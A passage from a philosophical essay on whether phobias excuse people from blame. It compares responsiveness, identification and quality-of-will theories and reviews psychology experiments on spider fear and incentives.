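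Todd and Tognazzini consider several repairs. One is that receptivity is also all of a piece, so anyone who can recognise some reasons can recognise them all. They find this even less plausible than the claim about reactivity, since people surely can have blind spots. A milder version says that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise the others. They find this attractive. If a friend admits that he should not have broken a promise to Jim but claims he cannot see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we suspect he is being obstinate. But they point out that Tony could be blind to everybody's pain and still be receptive to every other type of reason. He would then resemble Ivor, who heard the injured man shouting and walked home.

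A more direct repair is to require that the agent be able to recognise the sufficient reason he actually had. Tony could not do this when he slapped you, so he is not responsible for that, but he remains responsible for slapping Jessica. This repair is better because it makes his responsibility depend on whether he could recognise the reason he is supposed to have ignored, and not on an inference from how he treats other people.

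Tony has a local gap in the reasons he can recognise, and Fred seems to have a similar gap in the reasons he can act on. Todd and Tognazzini note that Fischer and Ravizza's theory allows for gaps like Tony's but rules out gaps in reactivity, because on that theory a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Without that claim, Fischer and Ravizza could repair the reactivity clause in the same way, by requiring that Fred be able to act on the reason he actually had, which was his daughter's wedding. Whether he would flee a fire would then be only one piece of evidence about whether he could have left the house for the wedding, and probably not a very important one.

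## Accounts based on what the agent endorses or cares about

Fred and the selfish walker who crosses bridges only for money may react to equally few reasons, yet only Fred seems to have an excuse. The strongest argument that this difference lies outside responsiveness is that we seem able to distinguish the two men without settling what either could have done. We only need to know what motive each acted on and what his attitude towards it was.

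Identification theories hold that an action is fully a person's own only if it comes from a motive the person endorses. These theories fit the way many phobics describe their fear, as something that gets in the way of what they are trying to do.

### Desires a person does not stand behind

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known identification theory in a 1971 essay, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* beside his own rival account. Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. A therapist who wants to feel a craving for heroin so that he can understand his patients has a second-order desire, even if he doesn't want to take heroin. Someone who wants a particular desire to move him to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A "wanton" has no second-order volitions. Animals and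 small children are wantons, because they do not care which of their desires moves them to act.

Frankfurt compares two addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. One hates his addiction and struggles against it, and the other is a wanton who takes the drug without caring what moves him. The unwilling addict has sided with his desire to abstain, so Frankfurt thinks this addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own.

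Webb, the soldier who could not make himself enter the tunnel, is in much the same position. He wants both to carry the radio and to stay out, but he wants the first desire to move him. Doyle, the sentry who slipped away from the shelling, may be content to act on his wish to live, in which case his retreat is his own.

Carl's case is harder for Frankfurt's account to handle. Carl may never have asked himself whether he wanted his fear of slipping to move him. Frankfurt says that adults sometimes act wantonly, and Carl may have done so, but it would be odd if that excused him.

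Watson objects that second-order desires are just more desires. If someone can be indifferent to which of his first-order desires wins, he can be just as indifferent about the second-order ones. Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment to one desire ends the series of ever higher-order desires. Watson answers that this is either arbitrary or concedes that the commitment matters rather than the higher-order desires.

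Watson's own theory distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face but sees no value at all in injuring him. On Watson's account, a person acts freely when what moves him matches his judgement of what is most worth doing. Watson mentions phobias as a possible source of actions that are intentional but not free, and he says that fear partly consists in an inclination to flee, which can arise whatever the person judges to be good. Watson's theory describes Webb better than Frankfurt's does, since Webb is presumably thinking about the tunnel and the platoon, not about which of his desires should move him to act.

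### The ashamed coward

But the Doyle who despises himself for leaving wants to be moved by his desire to stay, and he values staying more than leaving. On both theories, his flight is no more his own than Webb's refusal is, so shame could excuse a coward.

The difficulty extends to everyone who acts against his better judgement. Gorman's *What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?* describes Sam, a student who judges that she should study for an exam, plans to study, and cares about studying, but goes to a party instead. We do not usually think her good intentions excuse her. Watson concedes in a note to his essay that his distinction does not separate weakness of will from compulsion. According to Gorman, Fischer calls the problem "decisive" against Frankfurt.

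Some identification theorists answer that a person can identify with conflicting things at once. The philosopher Chandra Sripada calls the self a "mosaic" and holds that an action expresses a person if it promotes something that person cares about. On this view, Doyle's flight expresses him even though he is ashamed of it, because he cares about his own life and the camp. Gorman thinks this view is an improvement but still too demanding. If Sam had got up on a whim and paced around her room, it would be a stretch to say that she cared about pacing, but she would not have been acting under a compulsion.

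### Wanting to act and wanting the urge to stop

Gorman's definition of compulsion, unlike the usual one, does not require that the agent be unable to resist her motive. On this account, a person who is weak-willed or under a compulsion most wants to act on one desire but acts on another. If a weak-willed person reflected on the desire she was acting on, as she acted, she would want, at least slightly, to act on it for some aim other than getting rid of it. A person under a compulsion is either moved by the sheer force of the desire or gives in merely to manage it, typically to make it stop.

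Gorman calls the weak-willed person's attitude "minimal approval". This approval can be very slight, and the person does not have to think that she has a good reason. When we ask whether she would have approved, we have to leave the rest of her state of mind as it was. A tennis player who throws her racquet in a temper counts as weak-willed because she would have approved of throwing it at that moment, though not an hour later.

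The agent's approval must also be suitably connected to what she does. Gorman imagines a person who has gambled compulsively for years and wants to stop. One day the thought of winning some money slightly attracts her. If that thought has nothing to do with why she gambles that day, she is still acting compulsively.

Webb and the ashamed Doyle both most want to do their duty but do something else, so under the test each could be either weak-willed or compelled. (The Doyle who thinks that no road is worth dying for is neither, because he is doing what he most wants.) The ashamed Doyle acts on a desire to get away from the road, and Webb acts on a desire to stay out of the tunnel. If Doyle reflected on his desire while still as frightened as he was, he would give some weight to getting away, because he wants to live, and this aim helped to cause his flight. If Webb did the same, he would still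 believe that the tunnel is safe, so staying out would do nothing for his survival and would only end his dread. Doyle is therefore weak-willed and Webb is compelled, and Doyle's shame does not affect this result.

This is a good answer to the problem of the ashamed coward. It also suggests why the person's own view of the danger was the most useful of the proposed marks of cowardice and phobia. If he believes he is in danger, running away serves an aim besides ending his fear.

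The test does less well with Petra. She thinks a fall from the footbridge very unlikely, but she is two steps out and panicking. We must leave her panic as it is when we apply the test, and in that state she might well give some weight to not falling. If that helped to turn her back, she counts as weak-willed. Gorman accepts a similar result for a drinker who drinks mainly to end her urge but also has a faint wish to relax. Gorman suggests that an action could be more or less attributable to a person, depending on how much of the motivation behind it she approved of. That would soften the verdict on Petra, but many phobics probably give the danger some weight while they are frightened, so few would be fully excused. Gorman also says that people who are not acting compulsively may have other excuses, and Petra would need one.

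Another difficulty is that a person may approve of the relief that acting on an urge brings. Gorman compares two people who utter a slur in public. The first is hostile towards the group it insults. The second is not, but has Tourette syndrome, which in rare cases causes an urge to say slurs. The second speaker could have held the urge back until she was out of earshot, but that would have been uncomfortable. Gorman holds that this speaker is not responsible for acting on the urge, but may be responsible for failing to delay it, because she approved of relieving her discomfort.

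If Webb likewise stayed out to spare himself the panic, he is answerable for putting his relief ahead of the platoon's need for a radio. Gorman thinks that giving in to a compulsion for comfort is usually harmless because the timing rarely matters, but at the tunnel it matters a great deal. To decide how harshly to judge Webb, we would want to know how bad the panic was and whether he could have borne it. Gorman allows difficulty to play some part in the norms for managing compulsions, so what Webb could endure still affects how much we blame him, though it no longer affects whether he acted compulsively.

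### Caring enough about other people

Quality-of-will theories do not require a person to approve of his own motives. Arpaly, in *Quality of Will and (Some) Unusual Behavior*, holds that a wrong action is blameworthy if it shows ill will or too little concern for the things a moral person cares about. She calls this lack of concern "moral indifference". It requires some understanding of what one is indifferent to, so a cat that damages a computer is not morally indifferent to its owner's property.

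Her main example is a historian called Amina, who forgets to answer a colleague's email. The offended colleague says that Amina would have remembered an email from somebody famous. The department's secretary replies that Amina forgets those too, and even loses cheques made out to her. If the secretary is right, the forgotten email does not show that Amina thinks little of her colleague. Arpaly's "self-interest heuristic" is to check whether a person behaves the same way when her own interests are at stake. She says the heuristic is fallible because some people do not care much about their own interests.

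Arpaly leaves compulsions for later work, so what her view implies about phobias has to be partly inferred. Webb's offer to cross the ridge suggests that he is not indifferent, and the heuristic would support this further if he had once given up a well-paid job because it involved tunnels. But Doyle's flight shows too little concern for the people in the camp. If he is ashamed, he presumably cares about them somewhat, but still not enough.

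This excuses Webb without establishing whether he could have gone in. Even if somebody proved that he could have done so with a tremendous effort, on Arpaly's view we would still have to ask whether he failed to make the effort because he cared too little. She does think that we often ask what a person would have done if he had cared. But we ask this to learn his motives, and the answer need not tell us what he was able to do.

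Arpaly also describes a case close to Petra's. Fatma is too frightened to step onto a transparent bridge high above the ground, but she cheerfully lets her children explore it, so she clearly doesn't believe it is dangerous. Arpaly says Fatma has a "gut-level expectation" of falling, which is not a belief. She gives a similar explanation of a depressed man who misses a meeting because he feels, without believing it, that nothing he does will be any use. She thinks this gives him at least a partial excuse, and Petra could have one on the same grounds. Even if Petra gives some weight to falling while she panics, this doesn't show that she cares too little about her injured friend, so Arpaly's view gives a better account of her case than Gorman's test does.

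The account is weakest on how much concern is enough. If Webb would have entered the tunnel to save a screaming child, a stronger concern could have overcome his fear, and his concern for the platoon was not that strong. Arpaly can reply that a decent person's concern need not be strong enough to overcome every terror. She says that some people who fake illness to avoid military service are escaping a truly terrifying prospect and show neither ill will nor serious moral indifference.

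But shellfire is terrifying too, so Doyle would also have some excuse. The main remaining difference is that Webb was willing to risk his life for the others and Doyle was not. That is still a large difference, and it is probably what most people have in mind when they call only Doyle a coward.

### Watson's doubts about resistibility

A more traditional philosopher will say that all this is unnecessary, because the ashamed Doyle could have resisted his fear and Webb could not. Watson (1977) attacked this way of distinguishing weakness from compulsion in *Skepticism about Weakness of Will*, and Mele (2005) sets out and replies to his argument in *Weakness of the Will*.

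Watson asks why a weak-willed person fails to resist. Doyle judges that he ought to stay, but he leaves. If he chose not to resist his fear, Watson argues, he has changed his mind about what to do and is no longer acting against his judgement. He can't have tried too little because he thought the effort was not worth it, since judging that he ought to stay implies that it is. If he misjudged how much effort he would need, he made a mistake, which is not weakness of will. The only explanation left is that he was unable to resist, just as Webb is supposed to have been.

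Watson allows that weak-willed people can be blamed. On his proposal, a weak-willed person has failed to develop normal capacities of self-control, while a compulsive desire is one that would defeat even someone who had them. We could then blame Doyle if a soldier with ordinary self-control would have stayed, and excuse Webb if a soldier with ordinary self-control and Webb's fear would also have stopped at the entrance. This makes the verdict depend on what counts as normal. In an army where nearly everyone ran from shellfire, it would be hard to call any one man weak.

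Mele replies that a person can give up an intention without changing his judgement. In his example, a boy called Alex agrees to become blood brothers with a friend, which requires each to cut his own palm. Alex judges it best to go ahead and moves the knife towards his hand. When he sees how close it is, he stops because he is averse to cutting himself. He chooses not to fight the aversion just then, though he still thinks he ought to make the cut and is upset with himself for "chickening out". He soon tries again without looking, and succeeds.

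Alex's story casts doubt on Watson's claim about changing one's mind, though it does not prove that Alex could have kept going while he was looking at the knife. His second attempt shows that he had a way around his aversion, which is some evidence that he was not helpless. Mele thinks that relatively few desires are irresistible, and that people can often weaken a desire by attending to something else. Doyle, for example, might have thought about his brother in the camp instead of the shells.

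Other critics also defend the usual distinction. Smith, in *Rational Capacities*, ties responsibility to the difference between failing to exercise a rational capacity and lacking it, though he grants that Watson showed how hard it is to make sense of an unexercised capacity. *Weakness and compulsion* holds that compulsive agents are exempt to the extent that they cannot choose what they do, and so cannot control their actions by choice. Watson's argument therefore does not show that the ashamed coward is as helpless as the phobic, but it does mean that anyone who says the coward could have resisted has to explain why he didn't.

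### A phobia that someone welcomes

Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, whose craving is irresistible but who is delighted with it and would take steps to renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt says the addict takes the drug of his own free will and may be responsible for taking it, even though the craving would have moved him whether or not he wanted it to. It moves him partly because he is addicted and partly because he wants it to.

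Suppose Lorna is terrified of flying, and no treatment would have helped her. Her dying father, who lives overseas, has asked to see her, and she can reach him in time only by plane. She is pleased about her phobia because it spares her from visiting him. If it ever weakened, she would watch films about air crashes until it came back.

On Frankfurt's account, Lorna may be responsible for not going, because she wants to be moved by the desire that keeps her at home. Gorman's definition of compulsion does not cover her, since she isn't acting against what she most wants. Arpaly would presumably blame her if she stayed at home at least partly because she did not care about her father. All three must accept that someone can be to blame for not making a journey she was unable to make.

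Brink and Nelkin would excuse Lorna for not flying, because they require a volitional capacity that she lacks. They could still blame her for not telephoning. But they must accept that she is no more to blame for staying at home than a daughter with the same phobia who weeps at the airport, and many people will find that hard to believe. Fischer and Ravizza can hold Lorna responsible for her decision if she simply decided not to go and her phobia played no part, because the phobia then resembles the neuroscientist who stands by and never intervenes. If the phobia helped to keep her at home, they have to say which mechanism she acted from, as they did with Fred.

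Frankfurt's account has a more troubling consequence for people unlike Lorna. A man who has had agoraphobia for thirty years may make peace with it and come to like his quiet life. Once he stops wishing he could go out, he becomes more like the willing addict, and so more answerable for staying in. Arpaly can avoid this result, because a man can accept his condition and still care a great deal about the people he cannot visit.

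Lorna's approval might also have a suspicious origin. Suppose a hypnotist gave her both her phobia and her delight in it. Watson admits that Frankfurt's theory and his own have trouble with brainwashing, because both depend on whether a person's motives agree with her values or higher-order desires, not on how she acquired them. Fischer and Ravizza can say that an implanted mechanism is not her own.

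The verdicts differ in the opposite way when a fear is unwelcome but weak. Suppose the spider on the baby's bathtub had given Bob only a slight shudder, which he disliked and could easily have ignored, and he left the room just to make it stop. On the responsiveness theories, he is to blame because he could easily have stayed. Arpaly can blame him too, since anyone who cared about the baby would have put up with a shudder. Gorman has to classify his leaving as compulsive, however easy it was to resist, and can blame him only for choosing his own comfort while the baby was in the bath.

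## Does a phobia remove an ability or raise a price?

We know that Bob could easily have ignored a slight shudder and that Lorna could not have boarded the plane only because the examples stipulate it. Real phobias are harder to classify. When Webb stands at the entrance to a tunnel he believes is safe, perhaps nobody, including Webb, knows whether he is unable to go in or could go in but would suffer terribly.

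Suppose the sergeant could raise the stakes as high as he liked. He offers Webb a month's leave, then tells him that the platoon will die without the radio, then that Webb's own daughter is lying hurt inside. If Webb goes in at some point, he was apparently able to go in all along but was unwilling to face his fear until enough depended on it. If he would stay outside whatever the sergeant said, he seems to lack an ability, much as a man with two broken legs does.

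Whether the phobia made Webb unable to go in or only made it harder affects how much we can blame him. Inability excuses a person however much is at stake, but we have to weigh difficulty against what the act would have achieved. The man with broken legs does nothing wrong by staying outside, whether the platoon needs a radio or a pack of cards. If Webb only faced an hour of panic, we would forgive him for not delivering the cards, but perhaps not for leaving the platoon without a radio.

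### The conditional analysis and the red candy

On the conditional analysis of ability, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried (or, in some versions, if she chose to). A woman whose door is locked from the outside cannot leave, because she would fail if she tried. Her neighbour, who is staying in to watch television, can leave, because he would succeed if he tried. The analysis helps explain how someone can be able to do what she never does. Sugar in a packet is soluble because it would dissolve in water, and the neighbour's ability is the same kind of fact.

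The philosopher Keith Lehrer published a famous counterexample to the conditional analysis in 1968. Somebody offers a man a bowl of small red candies. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his arm, so he would take a candy if he chose to. But his aversion makes him unable to choose to, and Lehrer concludes that he cannot take one. The conditional analysis wrongly implies that he can.

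Webb is in a similar position if his fear prevents him from trying to enter. His legs work and the tunnel is open, so he would presumably get through if he tried. A defender of the analysis could add that a person must also be able to try, but this uses the notion of ability that the analysis was supposed to explain. Applying the analysis again doesn't help, since "Webb can try" would then mean that he would try if he tried to try.

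The analysis has the same problem with a woman in a coma, who might well raise her arm if she tried but cannot try. Lehrer's example is therefore good evidence against the analysis as a definition, but it is not evidence about phobias, because Lehrer stipulates that the man is unable to act. A real person with the same aversion might eat the whole bowl if offered a million dollars.

### Aversion as a price

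In *Abilities despite phobias?* (2024), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that phobias usually take away abilities. He points out that people often say "can't" when they mean that the drawbacks of doing something are too great. A father says he can't come to a meeting because he has to collect his children from school, but he is able to come and leave them standing there. A person with arachnophobia who says she can't pick up a spider may be using the word in the same way.

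Schwarz was once supposed to cut off a grasshopper's head after a neuroscience experiment. He understood this to be the most humane way to kill an animal that could not survive, but he sweated and shook and couldn't bring himself to do it. Still, he is fairly sure he would have done it to save his family from being murdered. He concludes that he had the ability all along, but also had a strong aversion that his reasons for killing the grasshopper did not weaken.

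He offers two arguments that phobias work like this. One is that phobias come in degrees. If a phobia made an act impossible, we might expect it to be all or nothing, whereas an aversion can be stronger or weaker. This argument is weak, because eyesight also deteriorates by degrees, and at some point a person can no longer read the number on a bus. A phobia might likewise make tunnels harder to enter until, beyond a certain severity, entering becomes impossible.

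His argument about how fear explains behaviour is better. Fear partly consists of a desire not to be in a certain situation. If a woman's strong desire not to touch a spider explains why she doesn't touch it, touching it must have been one of her options. If there had been no spider in the room, we would not have mentioned her desires to explain why she didn't touch one.

This is plausible for someone who thinks about touching the spider and decides against it. But a desire that disrupts a person's ability to choose can also explain why he fails to act. A salesman may want a contract so badly that his mind goes blank when the client asks him a question. His desire explains his silence, but it doesn't follow that he could have answered just then. Schwarz needs to show that phobic fear normally works by outweighing other considerations, rather than by disrupting the ability to choose, as the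 salesman's eagerness does.

Schwarz himself is unsure about the most extreme phobias, which can lead to panic attacks and a complete loss of control. Someone with such a phobia might not try to pick up a spider even to save her family. He suggests that she may still have the ability to do it, along with an aversion that no incentive could overcome. For the purpose of blame, an aversion that strong is hardly different from an inability.

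Schwarz has a theoretical reason to prefer his description. He thinks that rational decisions require people to know their options, and he would like to treat those options as things they can try to do. If phobias could remove such options, someone unsure whether they had a phobia would be unsure what their options were. Schwarz admits that allowing this in rare, severe cases would do his theory little harm. His theory gives him a reason to hope that phobias leave people's options open, but it isn't evidence that they do.

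Unlike Lehrer's man, Petra tried to cross the footbridge before she turned back. On the conditional analysis, her failure is some evidence that she was unable to cross, so the analysis does not always count people with phobias as able. But someone who thinks that a phobia makes an action harder to bear without removing the ability can say that she stopped trying when the panic became worse than she was willing to bear. We then have to ask whether she could have kept trying at the third plank.

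### Testing the will with incentives

The philosophers Timothy Duggan and Bernard Gert treat the ability to will an action as a separate ability. Lehrer's man can take a candy if he wills to, but he may be unable to will that. They propose to find out whether he can will it by asking how he would respond to incentives.

Incentives can be coercive, such as a threat of death or torture, which we could not reasonably expect anyone to resist, or ordinary, such as a moderate sum of money. Roughly, on their view, a person has the ability to will a certain kind of action if he would nearly always will it when he believed he had a coercive incentive to, and would at least sometimes will it for an ordinary incentive. He must respond in the same way to incentives against the action. Suppose somebody held a gun to a man's head and ordered him into a lift. A man who merely dislikes lifts would get in,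 but a man with claustrophobia who would still climb twelve flights of stairs lacks the ability to will to take the lift.

The test distinguishes a person with a phobia from a victim of coercion. When a shopkeeper opens the till because a robber threatens her, her will is working normally, and she would have kept the till shut without the threat. The robber's threat makes her unfree, whereas the man with claustrophobia has a problem with his own will.

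Duggan and Gert also require more than Fischer and Ravizza do. Fred, who would leave his house only in a fire, might respond to coercive incentives, but he never responds to ordinary ones. Duggan and Gert would therefore say he lacks the ability to will to go out, which fits our reluctance to blame him for missing his daughter's wedding. They might also disagree with Schwarz about the grasshopper. Schwarz counts himself as able, but he would fail their test if only a threat to his family could have moved him.

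People can refuse incentives on principle, which is a difficulty for the test. A pacifist might refuse to shoot a prisoner for any amount of money, and even at gunpoint. It would be strange to conclude that he is unable to will it, because his refusal is an exercise of his will. Duggan and Gert could reply that he would respond if he came to believe shooting the prisoner was right. Petra, however, already believes she ought to cross. So to distinguish her from the pacifist, we have to know what each thinks there is reason to do, as well as what incentives would move them.

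### Irrationality, hard choices and loss of control

Criminal lawyers face the same question when a defendant claims that he could not control himself. Stephen Morse argues in *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness* (1994) that the law rarely needs a special excuse for loss of control. On his view, a defendant who deserves an excuse was usually either irrational or facing a choice so hard that we could not fairly expect him to do the right thing.

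Morse distinguishes hard choices from physical compulsion, in which a person does not act at all, as when someone stronger moves her arm. A person who faces a hard choice does act, and Morse would excuse her if she faces an unjustified threat of ending up worse off unless she does wrong, if doing wrong is an excusable alternative in the circumstances, and if she is not to blame for being in that situation.

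Suppose a gunman threatens to kill you unless you kill somebody else. You might have an excuse if you obeyed, though many legal systems would deny it. You might have that excuse even if you were calm and your will was working well enough to save your life. If he only threatened to break your arm, you would have no excuse, however frightened you were. The excuse depends on how much harm we can fairly ask a person to bear, not on how irresistible the threat feels.

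Morse extends this to threats that come from a person's own mind. A man with a compulsion to wash his hands will feel awful if he doesn't. His wife might forgive him for rudely walking out to wash while she is telling him something important, but if she is choking, he has to stay and bear the distress. By this standard, Bob must bear his fear of the house spider at least long enough to lift the baby out of the bath.

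Morse once favoured a test based on the balance of pleasure and pain, but Fingarette and Hasse, who also rejected a separate test of volition, helped change his mind. He thinks that if we ask only whether someone was psychologically able to act differently, we will have to excuse cowards who really are afraid. This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to excuse Webb and blame Doyle, the sentry who fled the shelling, by comparing how strongly fear affected them, because Doyle's terror may have been as intense as Webb's.

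However, Morse's approach assumes that everyone can refrain from wrongdoing, even if some find it harder than others. A phobic may deny this. If Bob cannot stay in the room, telling him to bear his distress is like telling the man with broken legs to stand up. Morse would reply that a fear this strong makes a person irrational. He considers someone who is lucid but kills because she is morbidly afraid of bodily injury. He says many commentators would excuse her because her fear is irrational and she cannot weigh the alternatives, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat her as coerced.

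Morse applies this argument to phobias in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, his review of a book by David Brink. Brink treats some paralysing fears as failures of control, but Morse answers that a phobic person is irrational because that person is "incapable of accurately assessing the danger". He imagines a parent whose phobia keeps her indoors while her child plays in a childproofed garden. The child has a seizure, and the parent is too anxious to move. Morse supposes the law would excuse her, but says he has never come across such a case in the legal literature or in his practice.

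Morse's strongest argument against a control test is that nobody knows how to measure control. We can ask a defendant for his reasons and judge whether they make sense, but we have no way to distinguish an urge he could not resist from one he did not resist. Morse mentions a published test of self-control in which a central item was whether the clinician thought the subject could control himself. The study therefore found that subjects lacked self-control when the clinician said they did. After John Hinckley's trial, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Bar Association both recommended abolishing control tests for insanity.

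The case for Brink's position begins with the fact that people's desires don't always follow their judgements. Brink and Nelkin observe that a person may want a lesser good more than a greater one, or want something whether or not she sees any good in it. If she can therefore lack volitional capacity while her judgement is sound, blaming her just because she judged correctly would be unfair.

Brink also points out that irrationality can be hard to assess. Psychiatrists disagreed, for example, about whether Hinckley was deluded or merely grandiose. Morse accepts this but denies that irrationality is as hard to assess as loss of control. He is probably right, but the lack of a good test doesn't show that people never lose control, and he doesn't claim that it does. He says that the law should adopt an independent excuse once somebody can define and measure the incapacity. Until then, he thinks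 little injustice will result, because irrationality explains the cases in which people deserve an excuse.

This last claim is doubtful for phobias. It fits somebody who believes the spider will kill her, but Webb has assessed the danger of the tunnel accurately. Psychologists can investigate whether many phobics resemble Webb.

### Betting on the spider

*Fighting against fear* (Elsey, 2020), a University of Amsterdam thesis, reports three experiments on whether fearful people believe what they say about the things they fear. Participants estimated how likely various mishaps were and then had a chance to win money for accurate predictions.

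The first experiment included 145 psychology students, some of whom had a strong fear of spiders, heights or needles. Those who feared spiders imagined an encounter with a large house spider, and their median estimate of the chance that it would jump on them was about 40%. Then they predicted what would happen to fifty phobic patients who were supposedly going to meet such a spider in a treatment study, with a €50 prize for the most accurate participant. Their median prediction was that it would jump on 6% of the patients. Students with little fear of spiders gave median estimates of 6% for themselves and 2% for the patients.

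People might expect worse things to happen to themselves than to others, so the next two experiments concerned the participants' own encounters. One included 49 women, 25 of them very afraid of spiders, and the other included 48 women, all very afraid. Experimenters told the women they would stand barefoot next to a large spider and touch it with a brush. Each woman estimated the chances of several events, such as the spider running onto her feet. She then took the event she had rated most likely and divided €100 between betting that it would happen and betting that it would not. In each experiment, one randomly chosen woman would win whatever she had bet on the correct outcome.

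The fearful women gave much higher estimates than the others, but the two groups' bets were much more similar. When the women were standing beside the spider, the groups' bets did not differ reliably. The fearful women's estimates were closely related to how frightened they felt and only weakly related to how they bet.

These results count against Morse's explanation of phobias. If fearful people could not assess the danger, offering them money should not have made their predictions more accurate. They seem to have known what the spider was likely to do, even if they felt that something worse would happen. Elsey also cites research suggesting that only a small minority of phobic patients fail to recognize that their fear is irrational.

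Morse could still say that fear prevents phobics from using this knowledge when they decide what to do, and the experiments do not rule this out. But then their problem is no longer a failure to assess the danger, and his position becomes hard to distinguish from Brink's. The experiments have other limits. The participants had not been diagnosed, although their scores resembled those of phobic patients, and the bets in the last two experiments concerned only what the spider would do.

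Elsey expects fearful people to bet in line with their beliefs about how terrible they would find the encounter. A result from the first experiment suggests that such beliefs may be accurate. When students predicted what percentage of patients would be so scared that the encounter felt absolutely terrible, the median was 87% among those who feared spiders and 93% among those who did not. People without the fear apparently agreed that most patients would find the encounter terrible.

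Elsey paid participants for accuracy rather than courage, and nobody had to touch the spider. Still, fifty of the very fearful women took off their shoes and stood next to a live spider under a transparent cover after being told the cover was about to come off. They received €10 or course credit and a chance of winning up to €100. One woman in the second experiment dropped out because she did not want to do the task. The fifty had all volunteered, and people who could not bear to be in a room with a spider might never have signed up.

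### Paying people to face what they fear

Other psychologists have offered people more money for choosing something they fear. In *The cost of fear* (Pittig, Brand and colleagues, 2014), 51 people with a fear of spiders and 49 without one played a gambling game. Options that came with pictures of spiders brought higher rewards than options with neutral pictures, so a player who avoided the spiders lost money.

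The fearful players continued to avoid the spider options more than the others did, but they chose the advantageous ones increasingly often as the game went on. Pittig and colleagues conclude that fear can lead to costly decisions, and that the prospect of long-term rewards may reduce avoidance. Pittig (2018) reports that social incentives can also counteract avoidance. We would expect this behavior if fear made an option harder to choose without removing the ability to choose it.

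Research on how people make these decisions also suggests that they weigh fear against reward. In *Temporal dynamics of costly avoidance in naturalistic fears*, Boschet-Lange, Scherbaum and Pittig had people with and without an intense fear of spiders choose repeatedly between options with and without a spider. They report evidence that people gradually take in information about the fear and the reward as they decide. *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli* studied fears that participants had acquired in the laboratory. Participants' movements suggested more conflict when they chose to avoid the feared stimulus than when they approached it, but that analysis was exploratory and the monetary rewards were hypothetical.

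All this supports Schwarz's view of how fear works, at least for people choosing between options on a screen. But Webb may not be weighing anything when his chest tightens at the tunnel entrance.

*Facing Your Fear in Immersive Virtual Reality* provides the best evidence against treating a phobia as a stronger version of ordinary fear. It compared people with a spider phobia, people who were afraid of spiders but not phobic, and people who were not afraid of them. In one task, participants chose between a side with a virtual spider and a side without one, and in later trials avoiding the spider put them at a disadvantage. Almost half of the phobic participants, and nobody in the other two groups, avoided the spider every time.

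Refusing every time doesn't show that a person is unable to do something, because a stronger incentive might change his choice. Most people, for example, would refuse to eat a worm for fifty cents every time someone offered. In another task in the same study, phobic participants did approach the virtual spider, though they hesitated at the start and most of all in the last third of the way.

An experiment could vary the payment to find out how much each person would need. *Decrease in amygdala activity during repeated exposure to spider images predicts avoidance* gave participants a choice between looking at a picture of a spider for varying amounts of money and looking at a mushroom for nothing. They made these choices a day after seeing spider pictures repeatedly in a brain scanner, and again about six months later. If a woman refuses a small payment but accepts a larger one, she was evidently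 able to look at the picture when she refused.

Schwarz looked for evidence on whether an arachnophobe would pick up a spider to save her children and found none. These experiments do not provide any either, because their incentives were modest and their spiders were pictures, virtual, or under a cover. They show that reward can influence many fearful people, but not that every phobic would give in if the reward were large enough. Testing that by threatening someone's children would be unethical.

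### Approach tests and treatment

Psychologists also measure avoidance directly. In a behavioural approach test, a researcher asks a participant to go as close as she can to a live spider and records how close she gets. The participant may stop at the door, touch the glass of the tank, or let the spider walk over her hand.

After exposure therapy, people typically get closer to what they fear than they did before, and some who could not enter a room with a spider at first will hold it by the end. This improvement does not show whether treatment gave them an ability they lacked or made it easier to use one they already had. Learning to swim gives a person a new ability, whereas recovering from a toothache makes it less painful to chew, which the person could already do. An approach test, which measures how close someone will go to the feared object, would not distinguish between these two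 kinds of change.

During treatment, patients often take a step towards the spider while they are still very frightened, and their fear lessens only afterwards. A patient may therefore do something she would have called impossible an hour earlier. This suggests that some phobics underestimate what they can do, and it is one of the better reasons to think that a phobia often does not remove an ability.

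However, the patient has a therapist beside her who has broken the task into small steps and may have touched the spider first, while Webb has a sergeant shouting at him and a whole tunnel to get through. Her success shows that someone with a phobia can sometimes get around the fear with help and time, but it doesn't show that she could have overcome it alone at the moment somebody needed her.

An approach test may also change the fear it measures. *The Act of Measurement* describes a study in which 75 people with varying levels of distress about spiders took two approach tests, one with a tarantula and one with a house spider. They received no treatment, but the researchers expected the tests alone to make them less afraid. If that can happen, then when people are tested before and after therapy, some of their improvement may be due to the first test. For the same reason, we could not find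 out whether Webb was able to enter the tunnel on Monday by having him try on Tuesday and Wednesday.

Asking people to go as close as they can creates a further problem, because each person decides when to stop. A low score might mean that the person could not go any closer or that she did not think the test was worth the distress.

### What a large enough incentive would show

Suppose we found the missing evidence that Webb would go into the tunnel for his daughter. This would show that his phobia does not make entering impossible in all circumstances, but not that he could have gone in for the platoon, which was the reason he actually had. A threat to his daughter might drive him forward through a second fear, as the fire would drive Fred, or hold his attention so completely that he stopped noticing the walls.

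Morse agrees that extreme incentives prove little. He uses the example of an addict who would refuse a drug under threat of death, but only to show that taking the drug is not like a reflex. He says a fair test of control must concern what we can expect of people in ordinary circumstances, without such threats. On this point he is closer to Brink, and to Duggan and Gert, than their disagreement about volition suggests.

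Somebody who thinks Webb's phobia only raises a price can return to the difficulty for Arpaly's view: he apparently cares less about the platoon than about a child in the tunnel. But unlike the selfish walker, Webb thinks other people's need is a good enough reason to go in, and he wants to act on it. He may lack the ability to make that judgement move him as strongly as love for his daughter would. Few people can choose to feel as strongly about strangers as about their own children, and we don't usually blame them for it. We do expect them to help strangers anyway, which most people can do because helping doesn't require them to overcome a terror like Webb's.

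Even if Webb was able to enter the tunnel, he may still have an excuse. He offered to cross the ridge instead, which suggests that he found the panic worse than a risk of being killed, and the law sometimes excuses people who do wrong to avoid being killed. Morse could object that panic is not really as bad as death, however it seems to Webb, and that only a threat of serious harm should count. But Morse would then be judging Webb by what a reasonable person would find bearable, even though a phobia is a condition in which someone finds harmless things unbearable.

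## Can animals avoid something for a reason?

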